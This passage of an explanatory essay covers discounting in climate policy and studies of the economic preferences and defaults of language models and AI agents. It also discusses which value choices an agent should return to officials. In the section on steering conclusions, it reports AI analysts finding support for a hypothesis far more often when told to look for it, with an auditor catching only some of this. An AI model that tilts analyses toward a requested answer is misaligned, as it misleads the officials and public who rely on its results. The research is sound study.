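If the correct discount rate is 2 percent, the best policy is to pay to prevent the damage, and accepting the damage costs $3.8 trillion more. Accepting the damage is best if the rate is 3 percent, in which case paying costs $4.8 trillion more. The planner accepts the damage because this limits the loss from choosing wrongly to $3.8 trillion. This method doesn't require the planner to judge which rate is right or how likely each one is.

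The result can change if the planner considers other rates. With 1 and 7 percent in place of 2 and 3, the largest regret from paying is $9.9 trillion and the largest regret from accepting the damage is $27 trillion, so the planner pays. The regret from paying can never exceed $10 trillion, because paying costs $10 trillion, while the regret from accepting the damage grows as the rate falls. In this example, any range that goes as low as 1.6 percent leads the planner to pay, whatever the highest rate is.

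DeCanio and colleagues applied the rule to a simple climate-economy model with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, and six versions of the climate. They compared the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, plus a policy of no emissions cuts. They did this under nine sets of assumptions about damage and the cost of cutting emissions. Every time, the rule selected a policy that would be best at a rate of 2 percent. In seven of the nine sets, warming under the selected policy peaked below 2 °C even in the most sensitive version of the climate.

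The low rates have a strong influence here too. In one example from the study, climate change and the cost of preventing it have these effects, as a share of the present value of all future world output:

| r | Cost with the best policy | Cost with no cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 1% | 3.51% | 42.02% |

Doing nothing is a small mistake if the right discount rate is 5 percent but an enormous one if it is 1 percent. Some people defend a rate of zero, but the model DeCanio and colleagues used has no solution at that rate, so they used 1 percent as an approximation. If they had been able to include rates closer to zero, the rule would probably have selected a policy suited to a rate below 2 percent.

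They argue that people with opposed values might accept this method because it limits how badly a policy can turn out by anyone's standards. They compare this with Rawls's concern for the worst off. But the method ignores how many people hold each view, so a rate that one economist defends has the same influence as one that millions prefer. Heal and Millner instead weight each view by the number of people who hold it.

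The result also depends on measuring regret in dollars of present value. A low discount rate raises the present value of all future sums, so people who favor a low rate automatically have larger regrets. The planner could instead divide each policy's cost by the cost of the best policy. With rates of 1 and 7 percent, accepting the damage costs at most 3.7 times as much as the best policy, while paying to prevent it costs up to 87 times as much. By this measure the planner should accept the damage, whereas regret in dollars favored paying. Both measures seem reasonable, and choosing between them means deciding how to compare one side's losses with the other's.

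Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, acknowledges some limits of the 2022 study. The model fixed a single path for emissions without climate policy, although that path is very uncertain. It also measured welfare by total world output, so it ignored how income is distributed. Given the rates on the list, the study recommends a policy that happens to be best at 2 percent. Readers could mistake this for a finding that 2 percent is the correct rate, and the abstract comes close to saying so when it states that the analysis "points to use of" that rate.

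### Setting a temperature limit first

Governments could leave the discount rate alone and decide how much warming to allow. Stern and colleagues call their version of this the guardrail approach and describe it as what most countries have done in practice:

1. Ask how much warming would create a serious risk of extreme damage.
2. Set a limit that avoids this risk.
3. Check whether the world can meet the limit at an acceptable cost.
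4. Find good policies for getting there.

In 2015, countries agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. After the IPCC reported in 2018 that 2 °C was much riskier than 1.5 °C, many countries focused on the lower limit. Stern and colleagues say that falling technology costs also made a stricter limit easier to accept.

Nordhaus preferred a direct limit over a special low discount rate for climate policy because he thought the limit was more efficient and more transparent. A special rate can favor climate projects over cheaper ways to help the same people. For example, a government that used 1.4 percent for climate projects and 5 percent for everything else would spend up to $24.9 billion to prevent $100 billion of flood damage a century from now, but no more than $0.76 billion on medical research worth $100 billion to the same people at the same time. Someone who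 cared about those people would want the government to fund the research first if it were cheaper.

A temperature limit can favor climate over medicine just as strongly, but it does so openly, and voters can understand "2 °C" more easily than a discount rate. It is also more efficient in one respect, because a government can set the limit and still use its ordinary discount rate to find the cheapest way to meet it.

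A special discount rate doesn't always hide a value choice. Dutch guidelines discount health at 1.5 percent and costs at 4 percent, and Britain's old rules also used a lower rate for health. The Dutch rates imply that the monetary value of health will be 3.4 times as high in 50 years as it is today, and this assumption applies to all health projects. The same reasoning could support a lower rate for losses of nature, but not for every cost of climate change.

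Once a warming limit is set, modelers no longer need a damage curve to determine how much warming to allow. In Ye and colleagues' model, AI helps people adapt to warming, which lowers the best carbon price for 2050 from $132 to $105 per ton of carbon dioxide in the modest case. The difference is smaller with a 2 °C limit, because the planner must meet the limit regardless of how much damage each ton does.

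The value choice then lies in where to set the temperature limit. Scientists can estimate how much riskier 2 °C is than 1.5 °C, but their estimates don't settle which risks to accept or how much to pay to avoid them. Stern and colleagues think the cost of the Paris targets is acceptable, whereas Nordhaus, whom they quote, found that 1.5 °C is essentially infeasible in DICE. Some of that disagreement is about technology, and better evidence could reduce it. But whether a cost is acceptable also depends on how much people today owe to people later, and a government can set a limit without stating its view on that.

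Under a 2 °C limit, the discount rate still affects who pays. Suppose a government can stay within the limit either by preventing a ton of emissions for $100 today or by removing a ton from the air for $200 in 30 years. At 5 percent, the cost of removal has a present value of $46, so the government waits. At 1.4 percent, it has a present value of $132, so the government acts now. Two governments could therefore meet the same limit but leave very different shares of the cost to later generations.

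## What AI systems do when an economic trade-off is left open

Whichever procedure a government adopts, someone still has to make the choices its instructions leave open. Economists used to do this themselves. Now they and the officials they advise give parts of the work to language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. If users don't specify how to weigh growth against inequality, or a safe gain against a risky one, the model's answer will still reflect some weighting. Researchers have begun to measure these weightings, mostly with tests simpler than a climate model.

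### Language models in American rulemaking

Some US agencies already use language models to write rules, or plan to. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) describes several projects. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. The Department of Transportation has reportedly been planning to use Google's Gemini to write proposed rules. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, and other agencies are developing tools to sort public comments.

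Agencies disclose many of these projects in lists of AI use cases. These lists can show that an agency has a drafting tool, but not necessarily which parts of a rule the tool wrote or what the official asked for. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, recommends that reviewers of a draft also see the prompts behind it, because language models tend to give users answers they want to hear. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

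Ascher's examples are about finding, sorting and drafting text, not running a cost-benefit analysis. Agencies also have official discount rates, so a model has less freedom to choose a rate than it would elsewhere. But an official who asks for a draft analysis without mentioning the 2003 circular might get one that uses 2 percent, since the model has probably learned from text about the 2023 revision too. The circular also doesn't settle every value choice in an analysis.

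Some of these choices would be hard to catch in review. Ascher points out that an agency lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but can hardly check that the rule fits every relevant precedent. Similarly, an economist can easily check which discount rate a draft uses, but would struggle to confirm that the draft mentions every value choice that affected the result.

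### Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested what twelve models choose when nobody tells them how much risk to accept. They described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (how widely returns vary) and told the model to answer only A or B. Seven of the models have downloadable weights, so the researchers could use the internal scores for each letter to see how strongly the model favored one. For the other five, which are commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they estimated this mostly from repeated answers.

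They then fitted a formula to the choices:

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent, and β measures risk aversion. An investor with a β of zero considers only the expected return.

Every model was risk averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. To see what this difference means, suppose the safer portfolio returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the riskier one returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30 percent. The formula values them as follows:

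| Model | β | Safer portfolio | Riskier portfolio | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 4.6 | 8.8 | Riskier |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 3.6 | 0.1 | Safer |

Two people with the same savings and question would get opposite advice depending on which model they asked. Models from one company can differ too. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a β of 0.007, and the smaller GPT-4o mini had one of 0.004.

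When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, the models reliably chose it. They also rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But their answers depended partly on how the options were presented. When both letters labeled the same portfolio, most models strongly favored one letter. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means treating identical options equally.

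Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, because someone offered two identical portfolios gets the same thing whichever is chosen. They corrected for it in their estimates by asking each question again with the letters swapped. Ordinary users don't do that, so the order of the options could decide the answer when two policies are nearly equal in value. People are also most likely to want advice in those cases.

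The models were also sensitive to irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one already on offer, which shouldn't affect the choice between the original two. The addition changed how strongly every model favored one of the original portfolios over the other, though in some models only slightly. An official who adds an obviously bad policy to a list might therefore shift a model's judgment of the serious ones.

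Buchanan and Foster also showed that they could replace a model's default. They picked two values of β, calculated how strongly an investor with each value would favor one portfolio over another, and adjusted the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B until its scores matched. This kind of further training is called fine-tuning. On portfolios that the model hadn't seen in training, they measured these values:

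| | Target β | Measured β |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent to risk | 0.0001 | 0.000087 |
| Risk averse | 0.0045 | 0.00456 |

Contrary to the paper, both results miss their targets by more than the margin of error, but the misses are too small to matter in practice. A bank could use this method to match a model to a client's wishes. A company could also use it to give a model an attitude that suits the company, and users would find that hard to detect from the answers alone.

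The models in the experiment gave one-letter answers without reasoning first, and Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the same attitudes persist when a model works through a problem. Newer models may also behave differently. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested several model families with experiments from psychology and economics and found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

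### Sharing money

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, studied ten models with downloadable weights. It used a form of the dictator game in which Player A offers Player B part of a sum of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a selfish Player A has no reason to offer anything.

Most models offered close to half, while Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing. Cook and colleagues then estimated how much weight each model gave to avoiding unequal outcomes. In their formula, a weight above 0.5 on avoiding keeping more than the other player makes an equal split the best choice. Most models had estimated weights between about 1.5 and 3.7, while estimates for people are below 0.5.

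Some of this apparent fairness may come from misreading the game. When asked to justify an offer of 40 percent, Microsoft's Phi 4 wrote that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game Player A loses nothing if the offer is refused. Cook and colleagues found that models often drew on published research about such games, but the researchers didn't try to separate that knowledge from the models' preferences.

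The role that the researchers gave a model also made a large difference. In some versions, the model played as Player A. In others, it only advised Player A. These are the estimated offers for four of the models:

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing, game described as "you and I" | Playing, game described as "Player A and Player B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
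| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |

Three of these models advised keeping nearly everything but shared much more when they played. Economists and officials mostly use language models as advisers, so a test in which the model plays for itself may reveal little about the advice they would get.

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer a buyer a discount but gets the full market price if the buyer refuses. Offers generally fell, and both Llama 4 models offered no discount at all, even though the payoffs have the same structure. A model's behavior in one setting can therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in another, even when the payoff structure is the same. This doesn't prove that the models' fairness was shallow, since people may also think that a stranger deserves half of a gift but an institutional buyer deserves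 no discount.

### Judging policies and dividing budgets

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, used questions closer to government work. He told GPT-4o mini that it was a minister or central bank governor and asked how strongly it supported a policy, from 0 to 100. Each question included staff forecasts for seven outcomes, such as growth and unemployment, and each outcome could be higher or lower. He tested all 128 combinations 100 times for each of five kinds of policy and collected 64,000 answers.

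High unemployment lowered the score by about 16 points, environmental harm and inequality by about 14 each, and high inflation by 7. High growth raised it by only 3. Chupilkin describes this pattern as left of center.

He then asked four other models the questions about one policy, a fiscal stimulus. The table shows how many points three of the outcomes added or subtracted.

| Model | High unemployment | Environmental harm | High growth |
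|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −17.5 | −11.5 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | −36.1 | −22.6 | +6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | −12.1 | −6.8 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | −41.7 | −10.4 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −22.6 | −15.4 | −0.9 |

All five models reacted most to unemployment, but they made different trade-offs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave unemployment four times as much weight as environmental harm, while Gemini gave it one and a half times as much. A minister choosing between jobs and cleaner air could get different recommendations from the two.

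The low weight on growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Growth still rose by half a percentage point in the "low" case, compared with 2 points in the "high" case, so neither case involved a recession. A wider gap might well have produced a larger effect. Chupilkin also gave no figure for the environmental harm, so the models had to assume how severe it was. His forecasts covered only two years, so the answers can't be used to judge how the models weigh later generations. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

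In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models to allocate Spain's and Germany's social spending across twelve areas, based on a description of each country's problems. They ran each combination of model and country six times.

The average shares for pensions and older people differed widely:

| Model | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 8.0% |
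| Grok 4 | about 11% | about 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6% | 19.7% |

Of Spain's $390 billion budget in the exercise, GPT-4o gave pensioners about $31 billion and Claude about $100 billion. An official might choose between the models because of price or convenience, and that choice would change the amount pensioners receive by about $69 billion. Both models were fairly consistent in their answers for Spain, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

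Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report that pensions receive 40 to 45 percent of social spending in Europe, and conclude that the models underfund them by a factor of almost three. That overstates the gap, because the models' budgets also had to cover education, justice and other areas that the European figures don't seem to include. Comparing pensions with health care avoids most of this problem. Real budgets give pensions about one and a half times as much as health care, but the models on average gave pensions less. They also gave housing about four times its real share.

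The researchers suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A departure from current spending isn't necessarily a mistake, since many voters may want more spent on housing, but it is a problem when nobody asked the models to change the country's priorities.

Only Claude changed its allocation much between the countries, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each gave the two countries almost identical allocations, although the descriptions of the countries' problems were quite different. An official could easily assume that such a budget reflected the country's circumstances.

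People may also adopt a model's priorities without noticing. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a public budget before and after talking to a model. Those who talked to a politically slanted model moved their allocations toward its slant, even when it went against their original views.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Statistical work involves many choices that the person asking the question hasn't settled, though they are less obvious than the priorities in a budget. In a 2018 study, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

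Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents that wrote and ran their own code. They also tested whether AI assistance slows programmers down and whether people who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate. It cleaned the data, chose a statistical method and decided whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

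The researchers collected 4,946 analyses from four models. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each one and passed 67 percent. Even the analyses that passed reached different conclusions. On TV news, for example, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The agents had controlled for different numbers of factors, used different kinds of regression and combined the survey years in different ways.

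Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced such disagreements to particular choices. They gave 150 agents running Anthropic's Claude models ten years of trading records for a large stock fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6 percent a year. Both results can be right because the fund's price rose over the decade.

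The agents' choice of how to measure "volume" accounted for 95 percent of the variation in their answers about it. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure it spanned at most a quarter of a point. "Social discount rate" is similarly ambiguous because it can refer to δ or r.

Some of the choices depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one kind of statistic, while all 50 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 used another. Ascher suggests asking a model the same question several times, since agreement among the answers should increase confidence in the result. But someone who asked only Opus, even 50 times, would have seen complete agreement on the method and might never have learned that Sonnet usually chose a different one.

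Gao and Xiao also found that all 150 agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58 percent of the human teams in an earlier study had calculated changes relative to the previous period. The instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice by asking for an average yearly change. Even so, a user who assumed that the agents' answers covered every reasonable answer would have left out the most common human approach.

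After the agents reviewed each other's reports, 42 percent changed at least one measure, but their estimates remained about as far apart. When Gao and Xiao showed them the five top-rated reports, the estimates of agents that adopted the same kind of measure converged strongly, mostly because the agents copied. On trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If they had been working out which measure was better, most should have switched in the same direction.

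### Steering the conclusion

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was plausible and others that it was implausible. They told a third group to look for analyses that supported it, and encouraged a fourth to keep trying different methods until they found support. Agents in the fourth group found support more often than those told that the hypothesis was implausible, by 34 percentage points for the question about TV news and 66 points for the one about programmers.

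The auditor caught some of this:

| Instruction to the agent | Share of analyses the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is implausible | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| The hypothesis is plausible | 22% |
| Look for support | 53% |
| Search hard for support | 57% |

Rejecting those analyses narrowed the gap between the groups but didn't close it, because some agents had found support using methods the auditor accepted. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models doing the analyses, so it may have overlooked mistakes it tends to make itself.

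Telling an agent only that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. This is mildly reassuring for officials who reveal their opinions when they ask a question, but less so for the public, because an official who wants a particular answer can ask for it. Bertran and colleagues also warn that people can run many analyses and publish the one they like. If 30 percent of sound analyses support a claim, someone who runs ten has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one that does, and an auditor who checked only that one would find nothing wrong.

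### Choices that appear only in the code

An analyst can disclose a choice in the report or leave it in the code, where few readers will look. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared reports with code for 204 of the soccer analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Bertran and colleagues had collected, and for 19 by human teams from the original study.

The reports alone revealed about 64 percent of the AI agents' decisions and 53 percent of the human teams'. The AI reports disclosed somewhat more than the human ones, though the human sample was small. Between 7 and 9 percent of decisions appeared only in the code, or about four in a project with 50 decisions.

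Balaji and colleagues also looked for the decisions that best explained why some AI agents reported referee bias and others didn't. The most important was how the agent calculated standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. That choice affects how easily the estimated bias counts as statistically significant, and so how much evidence the agent needs before it accepts the claim, but it usually doesn't change the estimate. Rudner argued that scientists should set such a standard by considering how bad a mistake would be, but a reader who sees only "supported" or "not supported" can't tell whether anyone considered this.

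Together, the identified decisions explained about half of the variation in these verdicts, but less than a third in analyses held back for testing. The rest may come from choices too rare to study statistically.

Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions into 21 categories fixed in advance. Balaji and colleagues report that a third of the 1,120 decisions in these analyses didn't fit any of them. A list of the known value choices in climate models would probably have similar gaps.

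AI agents can also look for such choices deliberately. Gao and Xiao had agents reproduce ten published studies, list the reasonable alternatives at each step and rerun the analysis with combinations of them. In one study, the main conclusion held in 58 percent of the versions that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2 percent of those that used another reasonable one. The published papers mostly didn't mention the choices with the greatest effect. Testing a paper cost $28 to $96, so an agency could afford to do it routinely. However, the method can only test alternatives that an agent thinks of.

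### From patience to a social discount rate

Cook and colleagues also tried to measure how models weigh the present against the future. They described an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and a new job offer every day. A worker who accepts an offer keeps that wage for life, so a patient worker will turn down mediocre offers and wait for a better one. They calculated a discount factor from the lowest wage that a model accepted. The discount factor is the share of its value that income keeps when it arrives one period later.

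The average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Cook and colleagues note that these don't match the usual estimates for people, and the gap is very large if we take the factors literally. A period in the basic version of the game is one day, so a factor of 0.8 makes income a month away worth about 0.1 percent of income today. At a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, welfare a month away keeps 99.75 percent of its weight.

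These results probably reflect something other than time preference. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit the worker was already receiving, which makes no sense for someone who wants more income, however impatient. The worker also had some chance of dying each day, and Cook and colleagues suspect the models may have been responding to that risk. Many models recognized the problem as a textbook exercise, so they may have relied on material about it in their training data.

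Rewording the task without changing the arithmetic also changed the results, and not always in the same direction. For Mistral Small 3.1, the discount factor was about 0.18 when the task was to sell a financial asset and 0.64 when it was to find a job. For Phi 4, it was 0.58 with the asset and 0.20 with the job.

Even a better measure of an AI model's patience wouldn't show which δ it would use in a climate model. The job game is about one person's own income, so Schelling's distinction between impatience and caring less about strangers applies here too. An AI model could act impatiently in the game and still recommend a δ of zero.

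Buchanan and Foster's results are closer to the Ramsey formula in one respect, because η measures aversion to risk as well as to inequality. If we treat the portfolio as everything the investor owns, a standard approximation in finance gives an η about 200 times their β. The last column below combines that η with Stern's δ of 0.1 percent and growth of 1.3 percent.

| Model | β | Approximate η | r |
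|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.6 | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 1.4 | 1.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 2.3 | 3.1% |

If the four models set η according to their attitudes to investment risk, r would range from below Stern's rate to more than twice that rate. In DICE-2023, lowering a constant r from 3 to 1 percent raises the social cost of carbon more than fivefold. These figures only illustrate how much a difference in defaults could matter, because the experiments have not shown that a model would set η this way.

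None of the experiments described here asked a model to choose a social discount rate. A direct test would give an AI agent a copy of DICE and ask for a carbon price without specifying δ or η. The researchers would record which values the agent used, whether it mentioned them, and whether the answer changed with the wording of the request or the apparent politics of the user. The agent might use a rate it had often read about, or it might keep the program's default settings. If it kept the defaults, Barrage and Nordhaus would have chosen the rate, and the user might never learn that there had been a choice.

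## Which choices an AI running a policy model should return to people

An AI agent that kept DICE's default discount rate might be doing its best to help. AI safety researchers often call a system intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or body it works for. An intent-aligned AI can still make mistakes. For example, it might buy apples because it believes its principal likes them, when she would have preferred oranges.

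This definition leaves out the problem of working out what people ought to want, which suggests that AI systems should do the technical work and people should answer the questions about values. The discount rate makes the two hard to separate because choosing it is a value judgment within the technical work. An agent can't calculate "the optimal carbon tax" until somebody sets δ and η, though an official who asks for it probably thinks she has asked only for a calculation.

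A more attentive agent might not solve the problem, because the official may have no opinion about δ to discover, whereas the shopper prefers oranges whether or not the assistant knows it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides delegation into three steps: the principal works out her goals, conveys them to the agent, and the agent turns them into actions. The official's request goes wrong at the first step.

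### Five ways to answer one request

Suppose the official gives the agent a copy of DICE-2023 and asks what the tax per ton of carbon dioxide should be. The agent could run the model with its default settings and report the result of about $50 without comment. That is quick, and it is the right answer if she only wants the result from Nordhaus's model. But if she wants to know what her government should do, she adopts Barrage and Nordhaus's values without knowing it. Buchanan and Foster point out that when economic goals conflict, the choice depends on preference rather than analysis, so a person who delegates the choice also gives up the authority to make it, as the official does here by accident.

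A default also matters more when many people share it. Buchanan and Foster note that a model's attitude to risk is no longer a private matter when many people in the same market delegate their choices to it. If thirty finance ministries asked the same agent for advice, the same unstated δ would shape all their carbon taxes, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

The agent could look for official guidance instead. In Britain it would find the Treasury's standard rate of 3 percent, which gives a tax of $87 in DICE-2023. Somebody accountable chose that rate, and using it everywhere keeps departments consistent. But the agent would still have to interpret the guidance. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.5 percent for projects that help most in a disaster, which may include cutting emissions. At that rate, the tax would be roughly $290. An agent working for an American official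 would find rates of 3 and 7 percent in one document and an instruction in Clark's memo to avoid putting a dollar value on emissions.

The agent could also ask the official for δ and η before running the model. This gives her the choice, but if the agent uses those symbols, she will probably guess or ask what other people use. If the agent uses plain words, the wording matters. "Should future welfare lose 1 percent of its weight each year?" sounds much milder than "Should someone living a century from now count for 37 percent as much as you?", although both describe the same δ. Koopmans also warned against choosing δ before knowing what it implies, so it is too early to ask her before there are any results.

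The agent also has to judge whether a question is worth the interruption, considering how much is at stake, how sure it is of the answer and how annoying the question would be. But how much is at stake depends on the discount rate. In the example from DeCanio and colleagues, doing nothing about climate change was a small mistake at a rate of 5 percent but an enormous one at 1 percent. An agent that assumed 5 percent could conclude that the question was hardly worth asking.

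The agent could also run the model many times and report the tax as a function of the parameters. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, combining the Ramsey formula with DICE-2023's results at constant rates gives these taxes per ton:

| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0% | $176 | $87 | $49 |
| δ = 1% | $87 | $49 | $32 |

Conditional advice of this kind lets the official see the consequences of each choice before she commits to one. She can also see that two people with different values of δ might both support an $87 tax. But the agent chose the table's rows and columns, and an official who already has a tax in mind can find it in the table and adopt the ethical assumptions that produce it.

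Lastly, the agent could infer the official's values from her government's past decisions. Suppose the government once paid $20 million for a sea wall that would prevent $100 million of damage 50 years later, and turned down a similar wall that cost $30 million. Those decisions fit any r between about 2.4 and 3.3 percent, which in DICE-2023 means a tax of very roughly $75 to $130. With this method, the official doesn't have to answer any questions, and her government discounts future damage from warming at the same rate as future damage from floods.

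However, the government may have rejected the second wall because it had run out of money, or because nobody influential lived behind it. The two decisions also aren't enough to estimate δ and η separately. Even a perfect record would show only what the government did. Using that record to decide what the government should do next requires a moral premise, as discounting at market rates does. A minister who had just won an election by promising to do more for future generations would reject that premise.

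An agent can combine these responses, for example by running the model at the official rate, reporting the result next to those at a few other rates, and asking a question only if the answer could change the official's decision. It first has to know which of the model's many settings to treat this way.

### Three tests for returning a choice

The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus suggests that an agent should return a choice to people if it passes three tests:

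- People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about it.
- The recommendation changes within the range of values that people can reasonably defend.
- Nobody with authority over the matter has already decided it.

These tests come from a single case, so they may fit other models less well. The table applies them to a carbon tax in an imaginary country whose finance ministry has published values for δ and η but has no rule about damage abroad.

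| Choice | Could people who agree on the facts disagree? | Can it change the tax a lot? | Has someone with authority decided? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ and η | Yes, though some economists dispute this | Yes | Yes | Use the official values and say so |
| Whether to count damage abroad | Yes | Yes | No | Return the choice |
| Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | No | Yes | No | Report the scientific uncertainty |
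| Allowance for damage that studies leave out | Partly | Yes | No | Give a range and explain the judgment |
| How precisely the solver calculates | No | No | No | Decide for itself |

The test about agreeing on the facts is in dispute, because people who take the descriptive approach think economists can measure the discount rate. To them, an agent that asks an official to choose δ is asking her to decide something that is more a matter of fact than a choice. An agent therefore takes Stern's side on whether there is a choice to make if it asks the official, and Nordhaus's side if it looks up a market rate.

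The agent can partly avoid this problem by asking what the number is for. If the official wants to forecast the tax that countries would agree on, given how people save and invest now, market returns are the right evidence and she has no ethical question to answer. If she wants to know what tax her government should adopt, even using a market rate depends on a moral premise. She may well accept that premise, but the agent shouldn't accept it for her. If it uses a market rate, it also has to tell her which one.

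This argument holds even if some values of δ are better than others. Perhaps moral questions have right answers, as mathematical ones do, and a very capable AI could find the right δ. Even then, the official couldn't check the answer by waiting for evidence, as she can with a growth forecast, and no voter would have given the AI the authority to impose it. The AI could offer her its arguments, but an AI that argues well can also persuade people of false claims.

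Whether a choice changes the recommendation depends on what the official is deciding. If she has to set a tax from scratch, the discount rate always matters. If parliament has asked only whether $30 is too high, the rate may not matter, since DICE-2023 gives a price of at least $32 at every constant rate from 1 to 5 percent. For a tax of $100, the answer changes at a rate a little under 3 percent, so the agent could ask her only whether the rate should be above or below that threshold.

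But an agent that varies one setting at a time can miss the effect of changing two together. Suppose the official's country suffers a seventh of the world's damage and her government decides to count only that share. A ton then does about $69 of domestic damage at a discount rate of 1 percent, which still justifies the $30 tax, but only about $25 at 2 percent, which makes the tax too high. The discount rate didn't affect whether the $30 tax was justified when damage abroad counted, but it does now.

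Someone also has to decide which values of δ are defensible. An agent that tested every value preferred by an economist in Drupp and colleagues' survey, up to 8 percent, would find that δ affects almost every long-term decision, and would return the choice to people far more often than an agent that tested only 0 to 0.5 percent.

When someone with authority has already made a choice, the agent has good reason not to ask about it again. If every official picked a δ for every project, a government might give the same future child one weight in its flood plan and another in its tax plan. The agent should still state the official rate and its effect on the result, because guidance goes out of date and the person asking may be able to change it. A finance ministry's authority over discounting covers only its own government, so its guidance doesn't settle which rate a newspaper, a charity or another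 country should use.

### Too many questions, steering and the wish for one number

An agent that asked about every value choice would never finish anything, because even ordinary tasks involve them. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues, 2025) compared how six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and 100 Americans completed 30 such tasks. The models differed significantly on 27 of them. When adding up a restaurant bill, for example, GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10 percent, while Gemini and the human participants tipped nearly 20 percent on average.

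An AI agent should raise δ with people, even though few would want to discuss everyday choices such as how much to tip. A bad tip costs little and the customer can see it on the bill, but an unsuitable δ can change a carbon tax severalfold without appearing anywhere in the result. The agent can put the most important choices first, which for a carbon tax include the discount rate and whether to count damage abroad. An official with ten minutes should hear about those two and can find the smaller ones in an appendix. The Stern Review should have put its δ next to the headline result, not in an annex.

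A menu of options also steers people, because someone chooses which options to include, their order and their names. Calling one option "balanced" would push many officials toward it. No menu avoids this completely, but an official can show a menu to a colleague who disagrees with her or ask for an option that isn't on it, which she can't do with a default she has never noticed. For a yes-or-no decision, the agent can give a break-even discount rate instead of a menu.

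Some officials will want one number, and a tax law can use only one. The agent can provide it and state the discount rate in the same sentence, as in "$87 at the Treasury's rate of 3 percent, or $176 at 2 percent." People can still drop the second half when they repeat it, but they are less likely to overlook it than a table of assumptions forty pages later.

The official might tell the agent to choose the discount rate for her. People may reasonably delegate such decisions about their own savings, but an official setting a carbon tax is using public authority to weigh other people's interests. Those people should at least be able to find out that she let the agent decide.

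### Showing the choices as a tree

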